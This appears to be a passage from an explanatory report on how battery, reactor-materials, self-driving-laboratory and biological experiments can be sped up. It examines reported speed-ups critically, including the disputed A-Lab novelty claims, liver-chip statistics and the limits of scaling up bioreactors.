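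More recent work has begun to predict how long new battery designs will last. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025), Jiawei Zhang and colleagues trained an AI system on public data from small cylindrical cells and applied it to 123 large, flat cells in eight designs. The system predicted average lifetimes with an error of 7.2%, and they estimate that it would save 98% of the testing time. This is a stronger result than predicting the lifetimes of more cells of the same type, although all the cells were lithium-ion.

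### Driving is kinder than the laboratory

An accurate prediction of battery wear in the laboratory may not apply to driving. Laboratories usually discharge batteries at a constant current, while a driver accelerates, brakes and stops at traffic lights. Geslin, Xu and colleagues compared these two patterns of use in *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (2024). According to EVMagz, they tested 92 cells at 35 °C over two years.

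Cells discharged in realistic patterns lasted longer than those discharged at constant current. The constant-current tests underestimated lifetime by up to 38%, or as much as 195,000 kilometres for a typical car. (The researchers first published that figure in miles and corrected it in September 2025.) Underestimating lifetime is safer than the steel makers' error, which was in the opposite direction, but it may lead manufacturers to build batteries larger than necessary or to reject good ones.

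The speed of discharge mattered too. InsideEVs reports that cells discharged in realistic patterns lasted more than 1,600 full cycles when they emptied in two hours, but only about 1,250 when they emptied in ten. The slower cells probably lasted fewer cycles because batteries also age with time, and each slow cycle gave them more time to age. They still lasted longer in total hours of discharging, about 12,500 compared with more than 3,200 for the faster cells.

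Geslin told Technology Networks that batteries in private cars, which stand idle most of the time, age more from the passing of time than from use. A laboratory test that fits ten years of driving into a few months leaves out nearly ten years of ageing while parked. Heating the battery can speed up this ageing too, but wear from use responds differently to temperature, so no single test condition speeds up both by the same factor.

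### Ion beams in place of reactor neutrons

Inside a nuclear reactor, neutrons knock atoms in the metal out of place. Researchers measure the damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom has been displaced. Some parts of advanced reactors would have to withstand well over 100 dpa. Reaching that dose in a test reactor takes years and leaves the specimens radioactive.

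An accelerator that fires ions (charged atoms) at the metal can do the same amount of damage about 1,000 times faster. A fast test reactor delivers around a millionth of a dpa per second, so it takes about five years to reach 155 dpa. An ion beam delivering a thousandth of a dpa per second reaches 188 dpa in 52 hours.

Each displaced atom leaves an empty site, called a vacancy. In a reactor, vacancies and displaced atoms have time to move, meet and cancel out, or collect into clusters. An ion beam displaces atoms at a higher rate, so new vacancies and displaced atoms appear before the old ones have moved far. Researchers compensate by heating the specimen, which makes them move faster.

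Louis Mansur of Oak Ridge worked out how much heat to add. For the swelling that occurs when vacancies gather into tiny holes, one of his formulas amounts to

dose-rate ratio = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)].

This is the Arrhenius formula again, with T₁ as the reactor temperature and T₂ as the beam temperature. E is the energy needed to move a vacancy plus twice the energy needed to create one. If E is 4 eV, a plausible value for steel, a sample damaged 1,000 times faster by a beam than in a reactor at 443 °C must be about 85 °C hotter. Other kinds of damage depend on other energies, so no single temperature can correct for the faster rate in all of them.

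In 2014 Gary Was and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the two methods on HT9, a steel with about 12% chromium. One piece had received 155 dpa in a fast reactor at an average of 443 °C. They irradiated another piece from the same batch with iron ions to 188 dpa at 460 °C, after injecting a little helium because neutrons produce helium inside steel and iron ions do not. Swelling was nearly identical in the two pieces, and the sizes and numbers of particles and dislocation loops agreed to within a factor of two.

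The match is impressive for a test lasting days. But the temperature was only 17 °C higher, not the 85 °C the simple formula gives, and the dose was also different. The researchers could not have known these settings were right without the reactor specimen. In 2021 Stephen Taller, Was and colleagues extended the comparison to the swelling of T91, the tube form of Grade 91, at several doses.

Iron ions of this energy stop within about two micrometres of the surface, so the damaged layer is too thin to make an ordinary test bar for measuring toughness. Researchers have to press or bend tiny specimens instead, which can make the material seem stronger than it is. Ion-beam experiments also leave out slow, heat-driven ageing. With an activation energy of 2.5 eV, 52 hours at 460 °C is equivalent to less than a week of this ageing at 443 °C, while the reactor specimen had years of it. Radiation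 speeds up some of these changes, but not necessarily all of them by the right amount.

### What AI could shorten

AI can already shorten tests where early measurements contain signs of later failure, and it can also choose which tests to run. In 2020 Attia and colleagues combined the early battery predictions with software that chose the next charging method to try. In 16 days they searched 224 methods for those that made batteries last longest. They estimated that testing every method to failure would have taken more than 500 days.

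For creep, a better choice of tests might help more than a better formula. An AI system trained on the European data of 1995 would have had only 11 specimens that broke after more than 50,000 hours, and it could easily have repeated the committee's mistake. But it might have found that nearly all the evidence came from short tests and recommended tests under lighter loads. It could also examine specimens partway through a test for the first traces of the Z phase or of soft strips along grain boundaries, and flag a steel whose short tests should not be trusted.

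Some long tests would still have to continue, because only they can reveal a mechanism that nobody has thought of, but they need not always delay the use of a new material. With C = 20, a specimen kept at 620 °C ages about 3.6 times faster than a pipe at 600 °C. If both start on the same day, the specimen reaches the equivalent of 11 years after just over three. The plant's owner would then have about eight years' warning of a problem, which would be useful if workers can replace the pipe.

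## How much faster do automated laboratories find materials?

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with the kind of software that picks the next battery test. The software proposes a sample, the robots make and measure it, and the software updates its predictions and proposes another. The cycle repeats until the laboratory reaches its goal or runs out of time or chemicals.

An automated laboratory can run day and night and handle many samples at once. It may also need fewer samples, because it chooses them better. Headline figures for its speed often multiply these gains, although the gains have different causes and limits.

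### Choosing the next sample

Most of these laboratories choose samples by Bayesian optimisation. Suppose a chemist wants the temperature and mixing ratio that give the highest yield:

1. The laboratory tests a few settings spread across the whole range.
2. The software fits a smooth surface to the results. For each untested setting, the surface gives a predicted yield and a margin of error, which is usually wider far from the tested points.
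3. The software gives each untested setting a score that rewards both a high prediction and a wide margin.
4. The laboratory tests the setting with the best score, and the software fits the surface again.

One common score is

μ + κσ,

where μ is the predicted yield, σ its uncertainty and κ a number that the experimenter chooses. Suppose one setting has a predicted yield of 70%, give or take 2, and another 62%, give or take 10. If κ is 2, they score 74 and 82, so the laboratory tries the less certain one. If the yield there turns out to be 55%, the surface drops around that point and the search moves back towards the safer setting. With κ at 0.5, the laboratory would have tried the safer setting first.

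A laboratory that tests eight samples at once has to choose all eight before it sees any results, so it will waste some of them. If a search takes 96 one-day experiments run one at a time, it might take 120 in batches of eight, but the batches would still finish in 15 days instead of 96.

### The robot that worked nights

In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, researchers in Liverpool, described a robot that moves around a laboratory and uses the same instruments as a person. They used it to look for catalysts that use light to release hydrogen from water. They report that it did 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten quantities, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

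The robot worked for 172 of the search's 192 hours, according to Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*. A chemist on a 40-hour week would need about 30 days to work the same hours, so working through nights and weekends was enough to make the search nearly four times faster.

Other estimates are much higher. Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* reports that the robot found good conditions in two to three days and that a person would need several months, which makes the robot perhaps 30 to 60 times faster. At the headline's factor of 1,000, a person would need more than five years. Even the lower factor relies on a guess about how long a chemist would take, although the robot's time was measured.

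Setting up the system took about two years, according to ChemistryViews, though the team expected other laboratories to copy it much faster. If each search saves four months, six searches would save as much time as the setup took.

### How many experiments does better choice save?

The search speed-up is the number of experiments a baseline method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number a guided search needs. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 33 published values. The values ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and about half were between 3 and 18.

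The baseline in 19 of the 33 cases was choosing samples at random, which is easy to beat and which few chemists do. A random search needs 69 tries for an even chance of hitting the best 1% of settings, and 693 for the best 0.1%. Only seven of the 33 values came from running both the automated search and the baseline on real samples, and the rest came from old data or simulations.

| Problem | Variables | Baseline | Search speed-up | Source of data |
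|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis temperature | 1 | Human experts | 1.3 | Simulation |
| Battery life | 4 | Random | 2 or 5, depending on the algorithm | Old data |
| Colour response of metal nanoparticles | 7 | Random | 10 | Real experiments |
| Toughness of a 3D-printed structure | 4 | Regular grid | 18 or 56, depending on the target | Real experiments |
| Brightness of glowing nanocrystals | 9 | Evenly spread samples | 37.5 | Real experiments |
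| Conductivity and heating temperature of a metal film | 4 | Random | 100 | Model fitted to old data |

The speed-up depends partly on the shape of the problem. If good results occur only within a narrow peak, a random search rarely hits it. Halving the width of a peak in two dimensions leaves a quarter of the area, so a random search needs about four times as many tries. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the number of experiments a guided search needed grew only linearly with the steepness of the peak, so halving the width would roughly double it. The speed-up from guided search is therefore larger on harder problems, and reported speed-ups also tend to rise with the number of variables. But noisy measurements greatly increase the number of experiments needed to find a sharp peak.

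The choice of target matters too, as the 3D-printed structures show. A large speed-up can also yield only a slightly better material. For the same number of tests, the best of those structures was only about 1.2 times as tough as the baseline's best. The advantage in quality usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrinks as the baseline catches up.

Comparisons with people are rarer and more useful. In the temperature problem, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software ten. A harder test compared software with 50 chemists, using existing data on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but on average the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Knowledge of chemistry seems to help most at the start, so a laboratory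 that begins with an expert's guesses might do better than experts or software alone.

### Measuring while conditions change

Some laboratories get more data from each run instead. In a flow reactor, pumps push chemicals through a heated tube, and the slower they pump, the longer the chemicals have to react. Researchers usually fix the pump speed, wait for the output to settle and measure it once. In AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*, Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University says that a ten-minute reaction means a wait of 20 to 30 minutes per measurement.

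In 2025 Abolhasani's group reported slowing the pumps gradually and measuring all the time. The liquid reaching the sensor has then travelled at a changing speed, so the researchers must work out how long it really reacted. Alsaiari (2025), in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, a thesis from the group, gives the conversion. If the reaction time set by the pumps grows as τ₀ + αt, liquid leaving the reactor at time t has reacted for

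(1 − e^(−α)) × (t + τ₀/α),

apart from a correction for the pipe that leads to the sensor. Take the thesis's α of 0.6 and a starting time of one minute. Ten minutes into the run, the pumps are set for a seven-minute reaction, but the liquid coming out has reacted for only 5.3 minutes. The software files the result under 5.3 minutes.

This works only if each bit of liquid stays separate from the liquid before and after it. The group nearly achieved this with a tube 0.76 millimetres wide, coiled tightly with repeated right-angle bends. They tested it on quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size. The dots' colours matched those from seven ordinary runs to within 1%.

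NC State's *Researchers Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports at least ten times more data in the same time. Alsaiari gives an example with at least 720 data points in the time that ordinary runs produce 15. But only the reaction time changes during a run, so the extra points do not test new combinations of temperature and mixing ratio.

The saving in time is also smaller than the gain in data. Abolhasani's estimate of the wait implies that measuring the dots at each minute from one to seven would take 56 to 84 minutes by the usual method. A single run with changing conditions covers the same range in under 20 minutes, which is three to five times faster. The rest of the gain is finer detail between those points.

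### The A-Lab and its new materials

Powders are harder for robots to handle than liquids. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, weighs, mixes, heats and grinds powders automatically. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave it a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, or nearly so. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five initial recipes for each compound. An X-ray machine then recorded a pattern from each product, and other software used the pattern to identify the crystals in it.

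If the target made up less than half of the product, the laboratory tried again. It recorded which pairs of powders had reacted and used this record to avoid recipes that would produce the same unwanted compounds. In 17 days it tested 353 recipes. The paper originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

Chemists soon objected. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined 36 claimed successes, two of which had involved human help. They found problems with 35 and concluded that none of the products was new. In 18 cases the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one very badly, and three compounds were already in the standard database.

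The most common problem, in 24 cases, was that the predictions gave every atom a fixed place, so that magnesium and nickel, for instance, would alternate in a regular pattern. In real crystals the two often share the same places at random, and chemists had already made many of these disordered versions. Leeman and colleagues thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably compounds of this kind. Five were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

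An X-ray pattern cannot always show whether the atoms in a material are ordered or randomly arranged. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has only one electron fewer than an antimony atom, so ordered and random arrangements of the two give almost the same pattern.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the results. According to VentureBeat, the data supported the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients, but the ingredients alone don't show how the atoms are arranged. Chemistry World (2024) quotes Ceder as accepting that a person could analyse the samples better. He said the aim was to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

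Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published the formal correction, *Author Correction*, on 19 January 2026, according to *自律的科学発見の時代* (2026), a Japanese book on autonomous science. They say that "new" meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake, and stopped counting four that X-rays alone could not confirm. This left 36 successes out of 57, or 63%.

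In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty but not the whole criticism. They count a disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues see it as a different and usually familiar material. The evidence supports a narrower but useful claim, that robots can make many compounds that are new to their software, using recipes the software worked out. It does not support the claim that they discovered 41 materials. Sorting out the results of 17 days of experiments took more than two years.

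Only six of the 36 successes came from learning from failures and trying again. The other 30 came from the recipes based on published work.

### Results and plans in 2026

AI can propose materials far faster than laboratories can make them. 赵 (2026) reports in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* that a Chinese system screened 2.4 million crystal structures in the equivalent of 28 hours on a single graphics chip and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. The researchers have made four of these and confirmed that they superconduct, the best of them only below 6.5 kelvin. The A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day and needed about six per target. At that rate, it would take about 55 years to try all 68,000.

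Many proposed materials may also be hard to make. The company Discovered Materials tested seven AI models in its *Material Discovery Bench*, and the best model found an average of four new materials per run by calculation. Across all seven models, only one material had a plausible recipe, and the company was still trying to make the materials.

US national laboratories have automated several other parts of the work. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a robot. The system checks its own work for errors but still needs an expert to oversee it. *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) describes a system that runs complex simulations from start to finish but does not make materials. SLAC (2026) announced in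 October that it would lead a planned government project on self-driving research into catalysts, which has not yet produced any materials to judge.

Private companies have large plans too. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and co-founded Periodic Labs, argues that AI should move into the laboratory after its success in mathematics, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. Lila Sciences, an American company, is building what it calls AI Science Factories. Whatever a company builds or invests, it can show a faster search only by publishing how many experiments it ran and what baseline it used, and by letting outside chemists check the products.

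### Furnaces, films and measurements

A batch in the A-Lab warms at 2 °C a minute up to 300 °C, so that certain ingredients react before they evaporate. It then heats faster and stays at its final temperature for four hours. A recipe at 1,000 °C takes about seven hours before cooling begins. An X-ray scan takes eight minutes, so all 353 scans took only about 47 of the 408 hours in the 17-day run.

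The laboratory has four furnaces that hold eight samples each, but a second attempt at a target has to wait until the first has cooled. Running at night helps less here than it did in Liverpool, because a furnace in an ordinary laboratory can also run overnight. The robots also need some attention. Faults occurred at an average rate of about 3.9% across the A-Lab's stations over a year and a half, and people could fix them by hand. Sisson (2026) makes the same point about round-the-clock laboratories in the title *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

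A smaller sample would not react faster, because atoms have to move from one grain of powder into the next, and the time this takes depends on the size of the grains. If this movement is the slow step, grains ten times finer could react 100 times faster, by the n² rule for diffusion. Slow reactions were the A-Lab's main difficulty, affecting 11 of its 17 clear failures. Researchers got two more targets by grinding the products again by hand and heating them further.

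Faster measurement would save little time at the A-Lab, but better measurement would help a great deal. Chemists usually try to make a nearly pure sample of a new compound and then check its composition by a separate method. The A-Lab counted a sample as a success if just over half of it was the target. If the software misidentifies a product, the error also affects its choice of the next recipe.

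Thin films avoid much of the furnace work. A machine can produce hundreds of compositions in one run by depositing a film whose composition varies across a wafer. But atoms landing from a vapour settle almost at once, and the surface beneath can stretch or squeeze the film, so the film may form a crystal structure that a large piece of the same composition would not have. Its strength and ability to conduct heat can also differ, for the same reasons as in metal pillars and silicon wires.

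Even laboratories that make films very quickly need to choose well which compositions to try. There are about 490,000 ways to pick four elements from 60, and 84 ways to mix each set in steps of 10%. At 10,000 compositions a day, making each one once would take 11 years.

### From a gram to a factory

A recipe that works for a gram of material may fail for a tonne. Heat takes about two minutes to spread through a layer of loose powder five millimetres deep, but about three and a half hours if the layer is five centimetres deep. If the furnace is held at full temperature for four hours, the middle of the deeper layer would spend far less time at that temperature. Gases also escape from it more slowly, which can change the product. Engineers usually have to find new heating times, and sometimes a new kind of furnace, by testing larger and larger batches.

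The timeline below is for an imaginary battery powder. The durations are assumptions chosen to be plausible, and each step starts when the one before it ends.

| Step | Amount made | By hand | With automation | What saves time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a recipe | Grams | 18 months | 3 months | Small parallel samples, night work and better choices |
| Test the powder in small cells | Tens of grams | 6 months | 3 months | Many small cells side by side |
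| Find out how long it lasts | Tens of grams | 12 months | 2 months | Predicting lifetime from early cycles |
| Learn to make it in bulk | Kilograms to tonnes | 18 months | 18 months | Nothing |
| Test full-sized batteries with customers | Tonnes | 18 months | 18 months | Nothing |
| Build and start the factory | Tonnes a day | 36 months | 36 months | Nothing |
| **Total** | | **9 years** | **6 years 8 months** | |

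Miniaturisation helps only with the first two steps, where it, the robots and the software together save 18 months. The lifetime test saves another ten months, but only if the new powder ages enough like older ones for the prediction to work. A company could save more time by overlapping the steps, such as starting on the factory before the tests are complete, but it would risk building the wrong factory.

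For materials made in liquids, small equipment might also speed up the move to bulk production. A manufacturer can run many copies of the small reactor instead of designing a large one, which keeps the conditions inside each the same. Alsaiari's reactor holds 1.1 millilitres. With a five-minute reaction, it would produce about a third of a litre of solution a day, so making a cubic metre a day would take about 3,100 reactors. Each would need the right flow and temperature, and any of them could clog.

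## How far can biological experiments be shrunk?

Biologists can also run many small reactions side by side, in vessels much smaller than a flow reactor's tube. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, is a few nanometres across, so it fits easily in a drop too small to see. Cells and tissues need more space. The tanks used to make medicines can hold many thousands of litres.

### Molecules in drops

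To improve an enzyme, biologists make random changes to its gene, put the altered genes into cells, keep the cells with the best enzymes and repeat. Most changes are useless or harmful, so biologists may have to test millions of variants. Robots usually run these tests in plastic plates with hundreds of small wells.

In droplet screening, each test tube is a drop of water surrounded by oil:

1. A chip with very narrow channels breaks a stream of cells into drops roughly 20 micrometres wide, most of which contain one cell or none.
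2. Each drop also contains a chemical that glows after the enzyme has acted on it.
3. The drops pass one at a time through a laser beam, and a detector measures their glow.
4. An electric field pulls the brightest drops into a separate channel.
5. The biologists break those drops open and use the cells for the next round.

A drop gives an answer sooner than a well because the glowing molecules from one cell build up in far less liquid. If the cell makes r of them a second in a volume V, they reach a detectable concentration c after a time

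t = cV/r.

Suppose a yeast cell makes 100,000 glowing molecules a second and the detector needs a concentration of a millionth of a mole per litre. In a drop of five picolitres (trillionths of a litre), the cell would reach that concentration in 30 seconds. In a 100-microlitre well on a plate, it would take 19 years. A laboratory that uses plates therefore has to grow each cell into a large population first. Twenty million yeast cells would reach the concentration in 30 seconds, but growing that many from one cell takes about a day and a half.

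In 2010 Jeremy Agresti and colleagues used drops to improve horseradish peroxidase, an enzyme common in medical tests. They screened 100 million yeast cells in under ten hours with less than 150 microlitres of liquid, according to *High throughput mutagenesis and screening for yeast engineering*. *High-Throughput Screening in Protein Engineering* reports that this was 1,000 times faster than using robots with plates, so the robots would have needed about 14 months. *Droplet Microfluidics and Directed Evolution of Enzymes* reports a millionfold saving on chemicals.

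The enzyme itself improved much less. Four rounds of sorting roughly doubled its efficiency. The researchers then mutated the 18 best variants again, and after five more rounds the best was seven times as efficient as the natural enzyme. Its efficiency was about a quarter of the limit set by how fast molecules can diffuse together, so even a perfect search could have improved it only about another fourfold.

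Growth also limits how fast the rounds can follow one another. At Agresti's rate, sorting ten million drops takes about an hour. If the biologists keep the brightest 5%, the surviving yeast cells need six or seven hours to grow back to ten million.

The method also works only for reactions that can produce a glow, and the glowing molecules must not leak into the oil. Biologists can still select for fairly subtle properties. *Efficient molecular evolution to generate enantioselective enzymes* describes a search for an enzyme that makes one mirror-image form of an anti-inflammatory drug in preference to the other. Five rounds of selection from five million mutants produced a 700-fold improvement. A manufacturer would also need to know whether the enzyme survives months of use, which can't be measured from a brief flash of light.

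### Making proteins without cells

With cell-free protein synthesis, biologists don't have to grow cells for each test. They break open bacteria, keep the liquid that contains the protein-making machinery, and add DNA, nutrients and a source of energy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that biologists then don't have to put the DNA into living cells and wait for them to make the protein.

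OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to make this process cheaper. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 chose the recipes, and robots mixed them in 20-microlitre batches. After about 36,000 recipes, the cost of a glowing test protein had fallen to $422 a gram, 40% below the best published figure of $698.

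This is a real improvement, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from GPT-5's choices. Before the fourth round, the researchers improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the $698 recipe. Costs then fell sharply. The researchers did not test another search method with the same number of reactions, so the result cannot be used to calculate a search speed-up.

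Making the reaction faster would have saved little time. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, while a reaction usually took 20 hours. Even an instant reaction would have shortened each round by less than 5%. Most of the time went to other work, such as preparing chemicals, filling plates and deciding what to try next.

The researchers also found a large scale effect. They tested the best recipes in three kinds of vessel, always with 20 microlitres of liquid.

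| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Protein in 2-ml tubes (g/L) | In 96-well plates (g/L) | In 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Most consistent | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| Best in 96-well plates | $470 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

Smith and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to oxygen. Liquid in a tube has five times as much surface area for its volume as liquid in the smallest wells. The researchers also shook the tubes, while the robots usually left the smallest wells still.

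The recipe that was cheapest in tubes made less protein than the other five finalists in both kinds of plate, so a search that used only plates could have rejected it. The volume never changed, so the difference between tubes and plates came entirely from the vessel and how the researchers handled it. The recipes may also not suit other proteins. When the researchers used one recipe to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test.

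AI can also reduce the number of proteins that need testing. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins to bind to five targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and pick candidates. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound in laboratory tests. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory could test just 26, few enough to fit on a single plate, and have a 95% chance of at least one success. Some targets are surely harder than others, though, and a protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine.

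### Cells keep their own time

A cell divides no faster in a drop than in a flask. The table shows how many rounds of an experiment fit into 30 days if each round starts with one cell and ends with a million, which takes 20 divisions. The last column adds a day of other work to each round, such as changing genes and measuring results.

| Cell | Time to divide, in good conditions | Time to reach a million | Complete rounds, growth only | Complete rounds with a day of other work |
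|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes | 7 hours | 108 | 23 |
| Baker's yeast | 90 minutes | 30 hours | 24 | 13 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 20 hours | 17 days | 1 | 1 |
| Typical human cells in culture | 24 hours | 20 days | 1 | 1 |

If robots did the other work instantly, a laboratory could complete almost five times as many rounds with *E. coli*, but still only one round with human cells.

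Genes also take time to act. A human cell needs about 16 hours just to copy the gene for dystrophin, a muscle protein, because the gene is more than two million DNA letters long. An engineer can age steel faster by heating it, but human cells start to die only a few degrees above body temperature.

Biologists can save time by measuring a single cell in a drop instead of waiting for it to multiply. But genetically identical cells often contain different amounts of the same protein, so biologists need to measure many cells to get a reliable average.

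A drop can also be too small to feed its cells. At five grams per litre, a five-picolitre drop contains 25 trillionths of a gram of sugar, enough to build about 35 *E. coli* cells. Growth from one cell therefore stops after about five divisions. The drop works well for a quick enzyme test but not for finding out which bacterium would dominate after 50 generations.

### Miniature organs

Cells in a flat dish soon lose many of the abilities they had in the body. Organoids, which are small clumps of tissue usually grown from stem cells, keep more of those abilities and organise themselves into some of the structures of a real organ.

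An organoid without blood vessels cannot grow very large, because oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface. The centre of a ball of tissue runs out of oxygen when its radius exceeds about

√(6DC/q),

where D measures how readily oxygen diffuses, C is its concentration at the surface and q is the rate at which the tissue uses it. With plausible values for active tissue (two billionths of a square metre per second, 0.2 moles per cubic metre and 0.03 moles per cubic metre per second), the limit is 0.28 millimetres. An organoid much more than half a millimetre across would therefore start to die in the middle.

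Organoids also mature slowly. In 2021 Aaron Gordon and colleagues reported that human brain organoids began to resemble a newborn's brain tissue after 250 to 300 days, about the length of a pregnancy. Researchers who need tissue that mature have to grow it for most of a year.

In an organ chip, engineers arrange the cells and keep liquid flowing past them. The Liver-Chip, made by the company Emulate, has two narrow channels separated by a membrane with tiny holes. The upper channel holds the liver's main working cells, and the lower one holds three other kinds of liver cell, including resident immune cells and the cells that line the liver's blood vessels.

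In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) tested whether these chips could identify drugs that harm the liver. They used 870 chips to test 27 drugs on cells from up to three donors. The people giving the drugs and analysing the results didn't know which drug was which. Each chip took about a week to prepare, then received a drug for eight days. The whole study took 20 weeks.

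The researchers looked for visible damage, leakage of an enzyme that doctors use as a sign of liver injury, and a fall in albumin, a protein that healthy livers make. They compared the lowest harmful concentration with the highest concentration found in patients' blood. If the gap was too small, they classified the drug as toxic.

In the widely quoted results, the chips correctly identified 87% of toxic drugs (sensitivity) and cleared 100% of safe ones (specificity). Both figures come from the 18 drugs tested on cells from two donors, where the chips identified 13 of 15 toxic drugs and cleared all three safe ones. For all 27 drugs tested on one donor's cells, sensitivity was 77% and specificity was again 100%, based on five safe drugs.

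These numbers are too small to establish how often the chip would reject a safe drug. A test that wrongly flagged a third of all safe drugs as toxic would still pass all three safe drugs about 30% of the time. Ewart and colleagues also chose the cutoff between toxic and safe after seeing the results, to catch as many toxic drugs as possible without flagging any safe ones. With a cutoff and method from an earlier study of liver-cell clumps, sensitivity was 80%.

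The choice of drugs matters even more. Most came from an industry group's list for testing such devices, and 22 of the 27 were toxic, a far higher share than a company would normally expect among its candidates. Ewart and colleagues write that a drug that is toxic on the chip has a roughly 87% chance of being toxic in people, but that confuses sensitivity with the chance that an alarm is correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are toxic. The chip would flag 87 of them. If its true specificity were 90%, it would also flag 90 safe drugs, and fewer than half of its alarms would be correct.

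The toxic drugs had all reached patients despite animal testing. That makes the chip's performance impressive, but the study cannot show how many dangers the chip would miss that animal tests catch. Many of the researchers also worked for Emulate.

A good chip might reveal a drug's toxicity much sooner than a clinical trial. In a 1993 trial, the hepatitis drug fialuridine killed five patients through liver failure and other damage that appeared only after about two months or more. On the chip, fialuridine cut albumin production by at least half within eight days, at concentrations no higher than those in patients' blood.

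Rare reactions are much harder to find. The chip did not identify the antibiotic levofloxacin as toxic. The drug harms the livers of fewer than one user in a million, according to a report that Ewart and colleagues cite. Two other drugs were toxic to one donor's cells but not to another's. More chips from the same donors would not reveal a danger that affects only people with different genes, so a larger study would need more donors.

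### What US regulators accept

The FDA, which regulates medicines in the US, announced in April 2025 that it would reduce, refine or potentially replace required animal tests with methods such as organoids and computer models. Congress had already confirmed in December 2022 that companies could use such methods to support an application to begin human trials, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*. After its April announcement, the FDA proposed using fewer monkeys to test antibody drugs and fewer animals to test some cancer drugs.

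In March 2026 the FDA published draft advice on how to justify a non-animal test. A company should define the test's purpose, show that the test is relevant to human biology and gives reliable results, and explain how those results would help with a regulatory decision. The FDA did not endorse any particular method.

In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations and explicitly includes organ chips. The FDA says the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. The agency also published 25 examples from past drug reviews in which non-animal methods had been useful. It could still withdraw the rule if it received significant objections.

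The Liver-Chip does not yet have general approval for its intended use. Emulate submitted its full evidence, including results from three laboratories, in September 2026, and the FDA had not announced a decision by mid-October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Companies can already include chip results in an application, but they have to persuade the FDA that the results answer the question at hand. Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives* reports that FDA officials told reporters animal testing would not disappear entirely.

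### From a flask to a production tank

Many medicines, including insulin and antibodies, come from cells that manufacturers grow in stirred tanks called bioreactors. The size of the tank affects the cells only by changing their surroundings, mainly because a large tank takes longer to mix.

If two turbulent tanks have the same shape, the time it takes to mix them is roughly proportional to

(L²/ε)^(1/3),

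where L is the width of the tank and ε is the stirring power per kilogram of liquid. A 100,000-litre tank is about 46 times wider than a one-litre vessel. With the same stirring power per kilogram, it takes 46^(2/3), or about 13, times longer to mix. If the small vessel mixes in five seconds, the large one needs just over a minute.

Bacteria consume oxygen at the same rate in a small vessel as in a large one. A dense culture can use up all the oxygen dissolved in the liquid in about nine seconds unless air bubbles replace it. Fresh oxygen reaches every part of the small vessel within that time, but bacteria in the large one can spend many seconds in places with almost no oxygen, even when the average level looks adequate. Manufacturers also usually add sugar at one or a few points, so cells near an inlet get too much and cells elsewhere get too little.

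Stirring harder cannot solve the problem. Mixing the large tank in five seconds would take about 2,150 times as much power per litre. Starting from one watt per litre, the whole tank would need 215 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces, and the liquid would heat up by half a degree every second. Violent stirring can also damage animal cells.

Cooling also becomes harder, because the large tank has 46 times less wall per litre. A dense bacterial culture can give off more than ten watts of heat per litre, or over a megawatt in total, so the tank may need cooling pipes inside.

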